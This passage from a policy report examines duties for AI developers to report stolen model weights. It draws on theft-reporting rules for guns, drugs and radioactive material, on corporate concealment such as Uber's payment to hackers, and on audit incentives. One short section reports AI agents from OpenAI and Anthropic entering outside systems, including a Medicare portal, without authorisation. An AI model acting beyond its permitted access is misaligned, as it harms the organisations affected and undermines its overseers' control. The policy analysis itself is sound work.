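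Measuring security would be more practical than measuring thefts. An auditor could record how many employees can reach a developer's weights, whether the company caps outgoing traffic, and how quickly it fixes known flaws, then check again after a reporting duty takes effect. With so few developers, this would amount to a set of case studies. If all of them tightened security in the same year, they might be responding to the new law or to a widely reported break-in at a competitor.

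## What theft reporting for guns, drugs and radioactive material shows about diversion

A duty to report stolen weights has more in common with American rules on guns, controlled drugs and radioactive material than with breach-notification laws. Those rules are meant to keep dangerous items away from people who should not have them, whereas legislators wrote breach-notification laws mainly to help people whose personal data a company had lost. The rules on dangerous items have existed for decades, but there is little evidence on whether reporting a theft reduces diversion. There is more evidence on how much reporting depends on serial numbers and stock counts.

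| Item | Who must report | To whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns held by dealers | The licensed dealer | ATF and local police | 48 hours from discovery |
| Guns held by private owners | The owner, in a minority of states | Local police | From immediately to 7 days, depending on the state |
| Controlled drugs | Anyone registered to handle them | Drug Enforcement Administration | One business day from discovery |
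| Radioactive material | The licence holder | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and police for the most dangerous sources | From immediately to 30 days, depending on the hazard |
| Exported AI chips (proposed) | The holder of the export licence | Commerce Department | "Promptly" |

### Guns in shops and guns at home

A licensed gun dealer who discovers a theft has 48 hours to report it to the local police and to ATF, the federal agency that regulates guns, according to ATF's *Report Firearms Theft or Loss*. If a gun disappears in transit, ATF's *§ 478.39a Reporting theft or loss of firearms* requires the sender to report it. The dealer must also record the theft in the book that lists every gun entering or leaving the shop, and tell ATF if the gun turns up, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, *§ 27.478.39a Reporting theft or loss of firearms*.

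An inspector can check a gun dealer's theft and loss reports by comparing the dealer's records with the guns in stock. The Trace, a news outlet that covers guns, keeps a database of inspection reports. Its *27 CFR 478.39a* lists 49 cases in which inspectors cited a dealer for failing to report a theft or loss properly, about 3% of the reports in the database. Thirty-six of these cases ended in a warning letter, and in six the dealer lost a licence or could not renew it.

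Private owners have no such book and no federal duty to report. *Keeping Firearms Out of the Wrong Hands* (Burch, Clouse and Pietenpol, 2024) counted 15 states, plus the District of Columbia, that required owners to report as of December 2023. A later article by The Trace, reprinted by KVIA, put the number of states at 17. New York and Massachusetts require a report immediately or within 24 hours, Illinois within 72 hours, California within five days and Delaware within seven. Some states can jail an owner who deliberately fails to report, while one sets a $25 fine for a first offence.

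The police are supposed to enter a stolen gun's serial number in a national database so that any officer who finds the gun can learn it was stolen, but they often do little more than that. Some police officials told Burch and colleagues that their agencies barely investigated a stolen gun unless the theft was part of a more serious crime such as a burglary. *Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024* says that state reporting laws are apparently not strongly enforced, and found no studies of how often states had penalised anyone for not reporting.

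It is also uncertain how often gun owners comply with reporting rules. In a 2016 household survey, victims said they had reported about 75% of gun thefts to the police, though some may have said this because they knew they should have reported them. The campaign group Giffords cites an estimate that about 380,000 guns a year are stolen from owners, while reported thefts averaged about 205,000 a year from 2017 to 2021. If both figures are right, owners reported a little over half of thefts, but the figures come from different sources and years.

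More than 95% of stolen guns are taken from private citizens, who have the weakest duty to report thefts. AI developers are more like gun dealers than private owners in one respect, because they are businesses that a regulator can inspect.

### Whether the gun laws reduced trafficking

Police who recover a gun can ask ATF to trace its serial number to the first retail sale. A gun sold in one state and recovered at a crime scene in another may have passed through a trafficker, so researchers count such guns to measure trafficking between states.

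*Effects of State-Level Firearm Seller Accountability Policies on Firearm Trafficking* (Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2009) compared 54 American cities using gun traces, state laws and a survey of police practices. It found less in-state trafficking in states that strictly regulated and supervised dealers, and in states that regulated private handgun sales. The study examined seller accountability, so it is stronger evidence for inspecting dealers' records than for requiring owners to report thefts.

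Webster and other colleagues examined owners' reporting more directly in 2013. They found that states with mandatory reporting sent significantly fewer crime guns to other states, after controlling for gun ownership, neighbouring states' laws and other factors. Everytown, another campaign group, puts the difference at 30% in *Report Lost and Stolen Guns*. It also cites a 2012 study in which reporting laws were associated with 46% less traced movement of guns out of a state.

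These differences are surprisingly large for laws that states seldom seem to enforce. One explanation is that the reporting laws work mainly by exposing traffickers, who have more to fear from them than ordinary owners do. Another is that states with reporting laws also tend to restrict guns in other ways. The 2013 analysis found less trafficking in states that required fingerprints, gave officials discretion over permits or penalised buying guns for others. A regression across fifty states can only roughly separate the effects of such overlapping laws.

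*Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* followed all fifty states over eight years, so each state serves partly as its own comparison. It found that states with more gun laws sent fewer guns to other states. The paper notes that this association does not establish cause, and it covers gun laws in general rather than theft reporting alone.

RAND, which also reviews gun policy studies against a common standard, has been stricter. Its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reported no qualifying study of lost-or-stolen reporting laws, and Burch and colleagues say the same of its 2023 review. RAND (2026) says the final scheduled edition draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes* still lists reporting requirements among eight policies with no qualifying study for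 the outcomes it covers. These findings mean that nobody has tested the laws well enough to tell whether they work or fail.

One randomised trial tested a way to increase reporting. During the ten-day wait before collecting a gun, some buyers received a signed letter from government officials about gun crime and the buyer's responsibility to report a theft. These buyers later reported 18 stolen guns per 1,000, more than twice the rate among buyers who got no letter, according to Burch and colleagues. The trial showed that a reminder can increase reporting, but it did not show that the extra reports kept guns from criminals.

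### The excuse that someone stole it

A straw purchaser buys a gun for someone else, often someone who could not pass a background check. If police find the gun at a crime scene and trace it to him, he can claim it was stolen. Margaret Rose Henry, a Delaware state senator quoted by Burch and colleagues, described people who sell guns to criminals and then "miraculously discover that they're missing".

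A duty to report makes this excuse harder to use. If the buyer never reported a theft, claiming one later means admitting that he broke the reporting law, unless he can plausibly say he hadn't noticed it. If he reports a theft after every sale, he gives the police a record of how many thefts he has claimed. The Trace describes a Connecticut case in which reports helped reveal a pattern of suspicious purchases and supposed thefts.

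California gives gun owners five days to report a theft, starting when they discovered it or reasonably should have, according to *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*. This makes it harder for owners to claim they hadn't noticed the theft. The study also linked 126,941 reports of stolen guns to the state's records of sales and recovered crime guns. An investigator with the same data could look for buyers whose guns are repeatedly reported stolen soon after purchase.

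The reporting duty does less against someone who sells one gun and promptly files one false report. It also does little if the penalty is small. A trafficker who makes several hundred dollars on a sale will not change his plans to avoid a $25 fine, though he may worry about the attention it brings. In opposing Colorado's law, State Senator Jim Smallwood argued that the gun is already in the wrong hands by the time anyone reports it, and that the law makes a criminal of "somebody who got robbed".

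A developer's partner could use the same excuse. Suppose a cloud company holds a licensed copy of a frontier model and secretly sells the files to a barred customer. Months later the copy turns up, and a watermark like the one in Mistral's leaked model identifies the cloud company as its source. The company says hackers must have taken it. This claim is easier to make about weights than about a gun, because the company still has its own copy and no missing item to explain.

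If the company had a duty to report intrusions, it would have to explain why it had never reported this one. If it filed a false report at the time of the sale, investigators would examine its logs while they were still recent. But the federal bills and the laws of California and New York do not cover a company that only hosts a model, so developers would have to require reporting by contract.

Washington State rewards prompt reporting of gun thefts instead of requiring it. A gun owner there can face criminal liability if a prohibited person obtains the gun or someone uses it in a crime, but not if the owner reported it stolen within five days. A contract between an AI developer and its partner could do the same, but a dishonest partner could then escape liability by filing a false report. Making the partner pay for any leak of its copy, whatever the cause, would remove most of the benefit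 of a false report. But honest partners would then be liable for thefts they could not prevent, and some might refuse to host the model.

Even a full set of logs might not show whether a theft was staged. A partner could give its customer a password and let him "steal" the weights, and the logs would look like those of a real intrusion. Investigators would need evidence of the deal, such as a payment, just as they do with a straw purchase.

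### Missing drugs

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers everyone who may lawfully handle controlled drugs, from manufacturers to pharmacies and hospitals. Its regulations require them to notify the local DEA office in writing within one business day of discovering a theft or significant loss. They must then file a detailed report, Form 106, which since July 2023 has been due online within 45 days of the discovery. The form previously had no fixed deadline.

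A registrant must report every theft, even if it gets the drugs back or catches the thief. It has more discretion over unexplained losses, which it must report only if they are significant. The regulations list factors for judging significance, including the amount relative to the size of the business, whether particular people had access, whether losses form a pattern, and whether the drug is a likely target for diversion. Ten missing tablets may be a counting error in a large pharmacy, but theft is more likely if ten more go missing whenever the same technician is on duty.

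Registrants can apply these factors because they keep records of what they receive and supply, and must count their stock at least every two years. If a pharmacy starts with 1,000 tablets, receives 5,000 and dispenses 5,400, it should have 600 left. If it has only 520, it knows that 80 are missing, even if nobody saw them taken. An employee who steals tablets can falsify the dispensing record, but then needs prescriptions to match it.

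Theft reports can lead to investigations that find problems beyond the thefts themselves. In 2013 Massachusetts General Hospital told the DEA that two of its nurses had stolen drugs. The thefts totalled nearly 16,000 pills, mostly the opioid oxycodone. The DEA audited the hospital, which paid $2.3 million in 2015 to settle allegations that lax controls had let employees divert drugs. Fear of having to pay a similar settlement might make a careless organisation hesitate to report a theft. A use protection like the one in Moran's AI bill would have prevented the government from basing a penalty on the hospital's report, but not on evidence from elsewhere.

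The DEA has not always acted on the information it collects. A 2019 review by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency was slow to respond to the growth in opioid diversion and did not use its data systems effectively to detect it. The criticism was mainly about opioid orders and sales, which contributed far more to the problem than thefts did. Reports of stolen weights would be much rarer than opioid orders, and so harder to overlook, but the Commerce Department would still need people who knew what to do with them.

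No study seems to isolate the effect of theft reports on drug diversion. Such a study would be difficult because the same federal rules apply in every state and the DEA learns of many thefts only through the reports.

### Deadlines that depend on the hazard

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets reporting deadlines for radioactive material according to how dangerous it is. Its strictest rules cover Category 1 and Category 2 quantities, as defined on an international scale. A person handling an unshielded source could receive a fatal dose in minutes to an hour if it is Category 1, and in hours to days if it is Category 2.

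| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A Category 1 shipment goes missing | 1 hour, to the police and the NRC |
| A Category 2 shipment goes missing | 4 hours, to the NRC |
| An intruder steals or tries to steal Category 1 or 2 material from a site | Immediately to the police, and to the NRC within 4 hours of discovery |
| A smaller quantity goes missing, but enough to expose the public to a hazard | Immediately, to the NRC |
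| A smaller quantity still is missing and poses less danger | 30 days, to the NRC |

After a break-in, licensees must notify the police first, and their call to the NRC must not delay the police response. They must then send the NRC a written report within 30 days of that call.

These tiers depend mainly on facts the licence holder knows before anything goes missing. A hospital knows the strength of its radiation source, so it knows its reporting deadline without working out who took the source or why. The 24-hour deadlines in the state AI laws depend instead on how imminent the danger is, which a developer may be unable to judge until it knows who has the weights.

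A regulator could apply the NRC's approach to AI by testing each model for dangerous abilities and assigning it to a tier. A developer might then have to report a theft by phone within hours if the stolen model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but might have several days if the model were less capable. The deadline would be clear even if the developer knew nothing about the thief. However, developers would have a reason to argue for a lower tier, and regulators could not settle the dispute with a meter reading, as they can for radioactive material.

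The tiers would also need regular review. A cobalt-60 source loses half its radioactivity about every five years and eventually falls into a lower category. A stolen model becomes less exceptional as models that anyone can download catch up with it, but nobody can calculate in advance when they will.

The NRC also tracks the most dangerous sources from manufacture to disposal. Licence holders must report each transfer or receipt of a Category 1 or 2 source to a national system by the end of the next business day, and check the system's records against their own every January. If one company reports sending a source and the intended recipient never reports receiving it, officials have reason to investigate even if neither has reported a theft.

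### How often radioactive material comes back

Physical objects can be easier to recover after a public alert. In December 2013, thieves near Mexico City stole a truck carrying a hospital's cobalt-60 source, apparently without knowing what was in it. Mexico notified the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and searchers found the source two days later. They had only one source to find, and detectors could pick up its radiation.

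Countries share information about incidents involving radioactive material through the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. They reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Almost 55% of the thefts, or about 400, happened during transport. The material is still missing in more than 59% of those cases, or roughly 240. Over the past decade, the share of thefts during transport rose to nearly 70%, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

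These figures show that recovery is far from certain even when the stolen object emits radiation. They don't measure how much reporting helps, because the database has no comparable set of unreported thefts. Participation is also voluntary, and only 36 countries submitted reports in 2019, according to Power Technology. A rise in the count may therefore mean only that more countries are reporting.

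The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* includes incidents even when no one has proved that a thief intended harm. It sorts them into those with a confirmed or likely connection to trafficking or malicious use, those without one, and those not yet determined. According to Physics Today, nearly 8% of all incidents are in the first group and 24% are undetermined. Of the 147 incidents reported in 2024, three were probably trafficking or malicious use and 21 lacked enough information to judge (IAEA 2025). If countries had reported only incidents they could show were malicious, the IAEA would have learned of about three that year.

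Most reports are therefore about events that turn out to be innocent, such as mistaken disposal. The agency can sort through them because 147 incidents a year is a small number for an international body. Thefts of frontier weights would presumably be far rarer, although a duty to report failed attempts as well could produce many more reports.

### AI chips that go astray

Congress is considering a similar duty for advanced AI chips, which American companies may export only under restrictions meant to keep them from China and some other countries. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. A 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee would require exporters to "promptly report" to the Commerce Department if they got credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place their licence specified. The Senate version would also require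 reports of diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

The location check is meant to detect diversion, which a reporting duty alone does not do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says companies would keep the location data and alert the government only when they had credible evidence of a problem. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that the checks could create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems they power. Software that monitored every copy of a model's weights might carry a similar risk, because an intruder who took control of it would learn where the copies were.

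The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) relayed a report that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. The chip bill had not become law by early September, when PolicyRisk still listed the House version as in committee.

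The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers for credible information about chip smuggling (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). This could bring in reports that exporters would rather not make. A similar reward might encourage an engineer to report a theft of model weights that their company had not disclosed, or a cloud company's employee to reveal that a reported theft was actually a sale.

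Better control of chips could also hinder thieves who had to rent or buy them to run stolen weights at scale.

### What could stand in for an inventory

A gun dealer or pharmacist can discover a theft by counting the remaining stock. An AI developer still has its original weights after a theft, because the thief takes a copy. The developer could instead count the copies it has authorised and the times someone had the chance to make another.

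A register of authorised copies would resemble the NRC's system for tracking radioactive sources. For each copy, it could record the model version, the machine or drive that held it, who was responsible for it, why they needed it, and when they deleted it. When a developer sent weights to a partner, both would record the transfer, and they would agree by contract who must report a problem during it. Auditors could then search the developer's storage for copies missing from the register, such as an old backup or a researcher's test version. This would not locate copies already stolen, but it might find forgotten ones before someone stole them.

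Access logs could serve some of the same purpose as a pharmacy's dispensing records. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, and in one week the developer starts 300 servers that each read the whole model once. The storage system should have sent out 300 terabytes. If it sent out 301, somebody may have read a complete copy without a good reason. Real logs would be messier, because interrupted loads and tests would add to the total, and a patient thief could hide copying among them.

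A pharmacist can check the records against the tablets on the shelf, but a developer has only the records, so a thief who could alter them might leave nothing to contradict the altered version. If the developer kept one log on the storage system and another on the servers, under different administrators, the thief would have to alter both. But the two logs would still agree if he copied the weights from a server that had loaded them for legitimate work. The remaining evidence would then be the traffic leaving the building, or a drive that someone carried out.

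A developer can encrypt the stored weights and have a separate system release the key only to approved machines. Each release would create a record, giving the developer something more useful to count. To run the model, a thief would need both the encrypted files and a key, or a copy of the weights from a machine that had already decrypted them.

Weights also have a weak equivalent of a serial number. A developer can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file. But the hash changes if a thief alters even one weight, which he can do without noticeably affecting the model. A watermark spread through the weights is harder to remove. If each partner receives a copy with a different watermark, the developer can tell whose copy has leaked, although two partners could find where their watermarks differ by comparing files. The developer would still need the partner's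 logs, and probably other evidence, to tell whether the copy was stolen from the partner or sold by it.

California and New York might be able to enforce such record-keeping without a new law, through the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and follow. If a company promised in its framework to keep a register and reconcile it monthly, the state could penalise it for failing to, even if nobody had stolen anything.

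## Whether developers would find and report thefts

A register of copies and access logs help a developer find a theft only if somebody examines them and follows up anything odd. A duty to report can discourage this. Under the laws and bills described earlier, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a theft or has reason to believe one occurred, so a developer that never learns of a theft does not have to report it. If it does learn of one, it must decide whether to file a report, which depends partly on how likely it thinks others are to find out.

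### What a developer gains by reporting

A developer gains financially by reporting a theft when the penalty for hiding it, multiplied by the chance of exposure, exceeds the cost of reporting. That cost includes lawyers' fees, engineers' time and any business lost if the news leaks.

Suppose reporting a theft would cost a developer $20 million, and the developer would otherwise hide it for 60 days. Both numbers are invented. The table compares a penalty of $1 million a day, the maximum in the FRONTIER Act, with a single penalty of $1 million, as in California.

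| Penalty | Expected penalty at a 10% chance of exposure | At 50% | At 100% | Chance at which reporting becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for 60 days | $6 million | $30 million | $60 million | 33% |
| $1 million once | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | Never |

Under the daily penalty, a developer that expects a 10% chance of exposure saves $14 million by keeping quiet, while one that expects a 50% chance saves $10 million by reporting. Under the single penalty, keeping quiet costs the developer less than reporting even if exposure is certain.

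This comparison is a little too pessimistic, because a company that gets caught usually bears the costs of disclosure as well as the penalty. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, include both in a mathematical model of firms that must report breaches to a regulator. In their model, a firm reports only if its chance of getting caught is at least

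*C* / (*C* + *S*)

where *C* is the cost of disclosure and *S* is the sanction. With the invented numbers, the threshold is 25% for the daily penalty (20 divided by 80) and about 95% for the single one (20 divided by 21).

The cost of reporting matters as much as the penalty for not reporting. If a confidential report cost only $500,000, a single $1 million penalty would be enough to make reporting worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached one in three.

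Daily penalties can discourage developers from reporting a theft once the deadline has passed. Suppose a developer has hidden a theft for 60 days and a new manager wants to report it. Reporting now could cost $80 million, including the accumulated penalty. Staying silent for another 60 days, with a 50% chance of exposure, has an expected cost of $70 million, so the manager has a financial reason to stay silent. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to consider any good-faith effort to comply when it sets a penalty, which would let it impose a smaller penalty on a company that reports late.

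### Reasons not to look

The duty also makes it more expensive to find a theft. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance of theft each year, and better monitoring would raise its chance of noticing one from 40% to 80%. The developer would then find one extra theft every fifty years on average. If each report costs the developer $20 million, the duty adds $400,000 a year to the expected cost of better monitoring. A frontier developer is unlikely to give up good monitoring to save that much, since an intruder it fails to notice can stay and take the next model too.

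A developer is more tempted to avoid investigating when it has a specific suspicion. If an odd log entry has a 30% chance of being a theft, an investigation that would settle the matter has an expected reporting cost of $6 million. A manager could instead blame a faulty backup and close the case. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this because the countdown to its reporting deadline starts when the developer has facts that would support a reasonable belief, whatever the manager concludes. But if nobody investigates further, the developer may never have enough facts to start the countdown.

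### Attacks that companies kept quiet

Researchers can study concealed attacks only if someone later discovers them. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but had not disclosed it when an outsider discovered it. In the other 86, the company responded to the discovery by saying the attack was immaterial, or ignored the reports.

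Amir and colleagues then compared share prices, adjusted for market movements. In the month after the news came out, shares fell by an average of 0.72% for attacks that companies had disclosed and 3.56% for those they had withheld. When a company had kept quiet for at least two weeks, the fall was 4.83%. They conclude that companies hide more severe attacks and disclose milder ones.

Investors might also have been punishing the companies for hiding the attacks, so Amir and colleagues looked at other measures of severity. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The companies' own estimates of damage averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies in the two groups gave estimates, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence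 that companies hide worse attacks is therefore suggestive, and the strongest evidence comes from the share prices.

Amir and colleagues estimate from the price falls that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. By then, suspicion has lowered the share price so much that silence no longer helps. The calculation assumes that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would disclose, so the largest is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing that by 3.56% gives 40%. The estimate is rough because the average fall after disclosed attacks was too small to distinguish from zero.

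A developer whose weights have been copied would seldom face that much suspicion, because its service keeps running and no customer loses anything. Many of the attacks in the study came to light because customers noticed or the hackers boasted, but a spy with a copy of a model has no reason to boast. The 47 withheld attacks also don't show how often companies conceal attacks, since the study could not count those that nobody outside the company discovered.

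*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, attributes most failures to disclose attacks to fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. This fits awkwardly with their finding that high-tech companies, which they treat as the most likely to face lawsuits, made up 22% of the companies that disclosed and only 9% of those that withheld. The researchers' explanation is that the threat of lawsuits also makes hiding an attack more expensive. They add that high-tech companies may be better at finding and fixing attacks. Either explanation gives some reason to expect more reporting from AI developers than from an average company.

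*The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws* finds, from a literature review and qualitative analysis, that enforced sanctions produce compliance and that fear of reputational damage is a major reason for non-compliance. A duty to report confidentially, with a large penalty for failing to do so, would address both factors. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade shares on news of an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report the attack. Because this finding concerns insider trading, it is only indirect evidence for clear reporting duties.

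### Uber's payment to its hackers

The best-documented case of concealment involves Uber, the ride-hailing company. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), hackers found login keys in Uber's private code in October 2016 and used them to download the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a similar breach from 2014, and Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had testified to the commission about the company's data security.

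Uber did not tell the FTC about the new breach. Sullivan and some of his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement describing the break-in as research. Members of his team knew that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions" to the FTC. The existing investigation made exposure more dangerous for Uber, but it also made reporting the breach more damaging, because a report would have contradicted what Uber had already told the FTC.

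Uber kept the breach secret for more than a year. In 2017 a new chief executive discovered what had happened, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states and avoided federal prosecution by agreeing to help prosecute Sullivan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ*. Uber might have owed some of that money even if it had reported the breach promptly.

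A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025). The appeals court upheld the convictions and rejected his argument that the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

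Even without a duty to report thefts of weights, an AI executive who paid thieves to delete stolen weights and called the payment a reward for finding a flaw could face charges like Sullivan's. Simply not reporting a theft is less legally risky, because Sullivan was convicted of obstructing an investigation already under way, and prosecutors who charge someone with concealing a felony generally have to show that the person took an active step to hide it.

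OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI about a breach in early 2023, the New York Times reported in July 2024. A hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023. They did not disclose the breach more widely because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

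No current American law or bill on stolen weights would have required a report of that intrusion, because the hacker took no weights. But a developer whose weights were stolen could reason the same way about who took them, and the police or an intelligence agency might know that its conclusion was wrong.

### How long discovery and notice took in 2026

Two incidents in 2026, neither of them a theft of weights, give some idea of how long AI developers take to discover a problem and tell others.

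On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The company took at least six weeks to discover the incident and then at least ten days to report it. The reporting delay was longer than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act or the seven days in Moran's bill, though OpenAI may have spent some of that time confirming what the agent had done.

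Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests going back to April. The earliest break-in was at least three months old by then, but the dates alone do not show how long Anthropic took to notice it.

In 84 days, a thief sending ten megabits per second could copy the one-terabyte model described earlier nine times. A theft of weights might take more or less than 84 days to find. Developers probably watch the systems that hold their weights more closely than they watch everything an agent does online, so they might find a theft sooner. But it could also take longer, because the companies had their own records of what the agents had done, and a skilled thief would try to leave none.

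Few developers had publicly promised to report serious incidents before SB 53 required it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced technology, found no published framework for doing so at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute it had internal plans for responding to incidents, so the lack of a published framework does not mean a company was unprepared. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group studied regularly reported incidents. Both findings date from after SB 53 was signed but before it took effect in January 2026, and the developers may have changed their practices since.

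### Logs and audits

If a regulator finds an unreported theft, it may be unable to tell whether the developer hid it or missed it. In Laube and Böhme's model, the firm therefore pays the sanction in both cases. This gives firms a reason to look for thefts, but it also punishes an honest firm that was fooled by a skilled attacker. The AI laws and bills penalise only a failure to report what the developer knew or had grounds to believe, which is fairer but still gives developers a reason not to look.

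A law could instead require developers to keep records of who opened the weight files, how much data left the storage system, which alerts went off and who closed them. It could then penalise a developer for missing records even if nobody could prove a theft. An auditor could also see, for example, that an engineer had flagged a transfer and a manager had closed the alert without investigating. Developers would have to keep the records for longer than it usually takes to discover a theft, because a company that deletes its logs after 90 days has little to examine if it discovers a theft after six months.

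The EU Code comes closer than the American laws to requiring developers to look for thefts. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must monitor outside sources such as news reports and incident databases, give users and others a way to report incidents, and keep the documentation for at least five years. These measures could help if a researcher recognised a stolen model behind a suspicious service, but they would help less if the thief kept the copy private.

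Audits directly affect the chance of exposure. With the daily penalty in the invented example, a developer would need to face at least a 25% chance of getting caught. A regulator could achieve this by auditing one developer in four during each 60-day period if every audit found every hidden theft, as Laube and Böhme assume. For weights, where the traces are indirect, an audit might find only half of the hidden thefts. The regulator would then have to audit half of the developers, which is feasible for the handful of companies that train frontier models. With a single $1 million penalty, even auditing every developer would not be enough unless the audits found at least 95% of hidden thefts.

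Audits have costs too. In the model, a reporting duty enforced by audits reduces total losses only when four conditions hold: a breach at one firm easily spreads to others, reporting costs firms little, the authority is good at passing on what it learns, and firms seldom miss breaches. At least the third is doubtful for AI, since no office has yet handled a report of stolen frontier weights. A second model, from *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), suggests that firms with a duty to report may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some ways of enforcing the duty shift spending back towards prevention. Too little prevention would be especially harmful for weights, because detecting a completed theft doesn't bring the copy back.

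Bommasani told CalMatters that SB 53's effectiveness will depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get. An agency without engineers could hold a developer's logs for months and learn little from them.

### Employees who know

A theft is harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose ten employees know, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling an official. The chance that at least one tells is about 40%, high enough to make reporting cheaper for the developer under the daily penalty. If each has only a 2% chance, the chance that at least one tells is about 18%, and the developer saves money by keeping quiet. In this invented example, small changes in employees' willingness to speak can change the developer's decision.

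Real employees take cues from one another, so their choices are not independent. A company can also limit who knows about a theft. Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel about the agreement with the hackers, and he misled the new chief executive about the extent of the breach.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents, so a security engineer who investigates access to weights probably qualifies. The protection is less certain for a network technician who notices strange traffic, and a contractor may have no protection. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. At Uber, such a channel might have let employees inform officers and directors without going through the security chief.

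The daily penalties in Moran's bill give companies a strong reason to report thefts if they expect to be exposed. But the bill has no whistleblower provision, so it does little to encourage the people most likely to expose them.

### Whether use protection shields carelessness

Use protection lowers the cost of reporting. In the invented example, suppose $12 million of the $20 million cost is liability that the report would help others prove. If use protection removed all of it, reporting would cost $8 million, while getting caught would still cost $80 million under the daily penalty. The developer would then report once the chance of exposure reached 10%, instead of 25%. With a single $1 million penalty, the threshold would fall from 95% to 38%. Use protection could thus encourage reporting much as a larger fine would, because only a company that reports receives it.

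The objection to protecting developers that report thefts is that it shields negligence. Suppose a developer leaves its weights on a server with an obvious password and somebody copies them. Moran's bill would require the developer to report the safeguard that failed, as far as it knew. Officials could not use that report, which amounts to a confession, to penalise the developer for careless security. A developer that expects this protection has less reason to pay for better security.

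The bill still lets anyone establish liability with information obtained independently of the report. Under the text Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the protection covers only the report and any communications and material that the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it. Access logs existed before the report and serve other purposes, so a customer who sued the developer could still demand them. An investigator's analysis that the developer also used to repair its systems would probably be available too, unless another legal privilege protected it.

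This answer works better for private lawsuits than for government cases. A customer who has never seen the report can clearly gather evidence independently of it. An official who has read the report and then demands the logs mentioned in it will have trouble showing that this evidence was obtained independently, and the bill does not define "independently". When American prosecutors compel a witness to testify under immunity, they must later prove that their evidence came from a source other than that testimony, and a court might read Moran's bill in a similar way. The government could reduce the problem by keeping the officials who read reports apart from those who investigate negligence.

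The protection bars use of the report against the developer that submitted it but does not mention the developer's executives or staff, which could also discourage reporting. A security chief who remembers Sullivan might worry that a candid report would protect the company but could still be used against the person who wrote it. Extending the protection to individuals would ease that fear, though it could also protect an executive who had helped to hide the theft before the company reported it.

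If a careless developer kept poor logs, there might be no good evidence of what went wrong except its own report, and use protection would then shield its negligence in practice. Requiring developers to keep logs would largely solve this. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department inspect records and issue regulations to carry out the law, but it does not expressly require logs. A developer could argue that the power to collect reports does not let the department dictate what developers record.

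## What event should trigger a report

A developer that keeps good logs will find many odd entries and very few thefts, so legislators have to decide which events developers should report to the government. Suppose an alarm goes off when an engineer's account opens the files of an unreleased model. An analyst finds that an outsider was using the account. Traffic records then show that a copy left the developer's network, and a year later somebody uses it to hurt people. The law could require a report at any of these points, or after a serious theft attempt that failed.

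| Trigger | What the recipient could still do | False reports | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alert | Compare it with alerts elsewhere, perhaps help trace a transfer in progress | Nearly all | Little, but the developer sets its own alarms |
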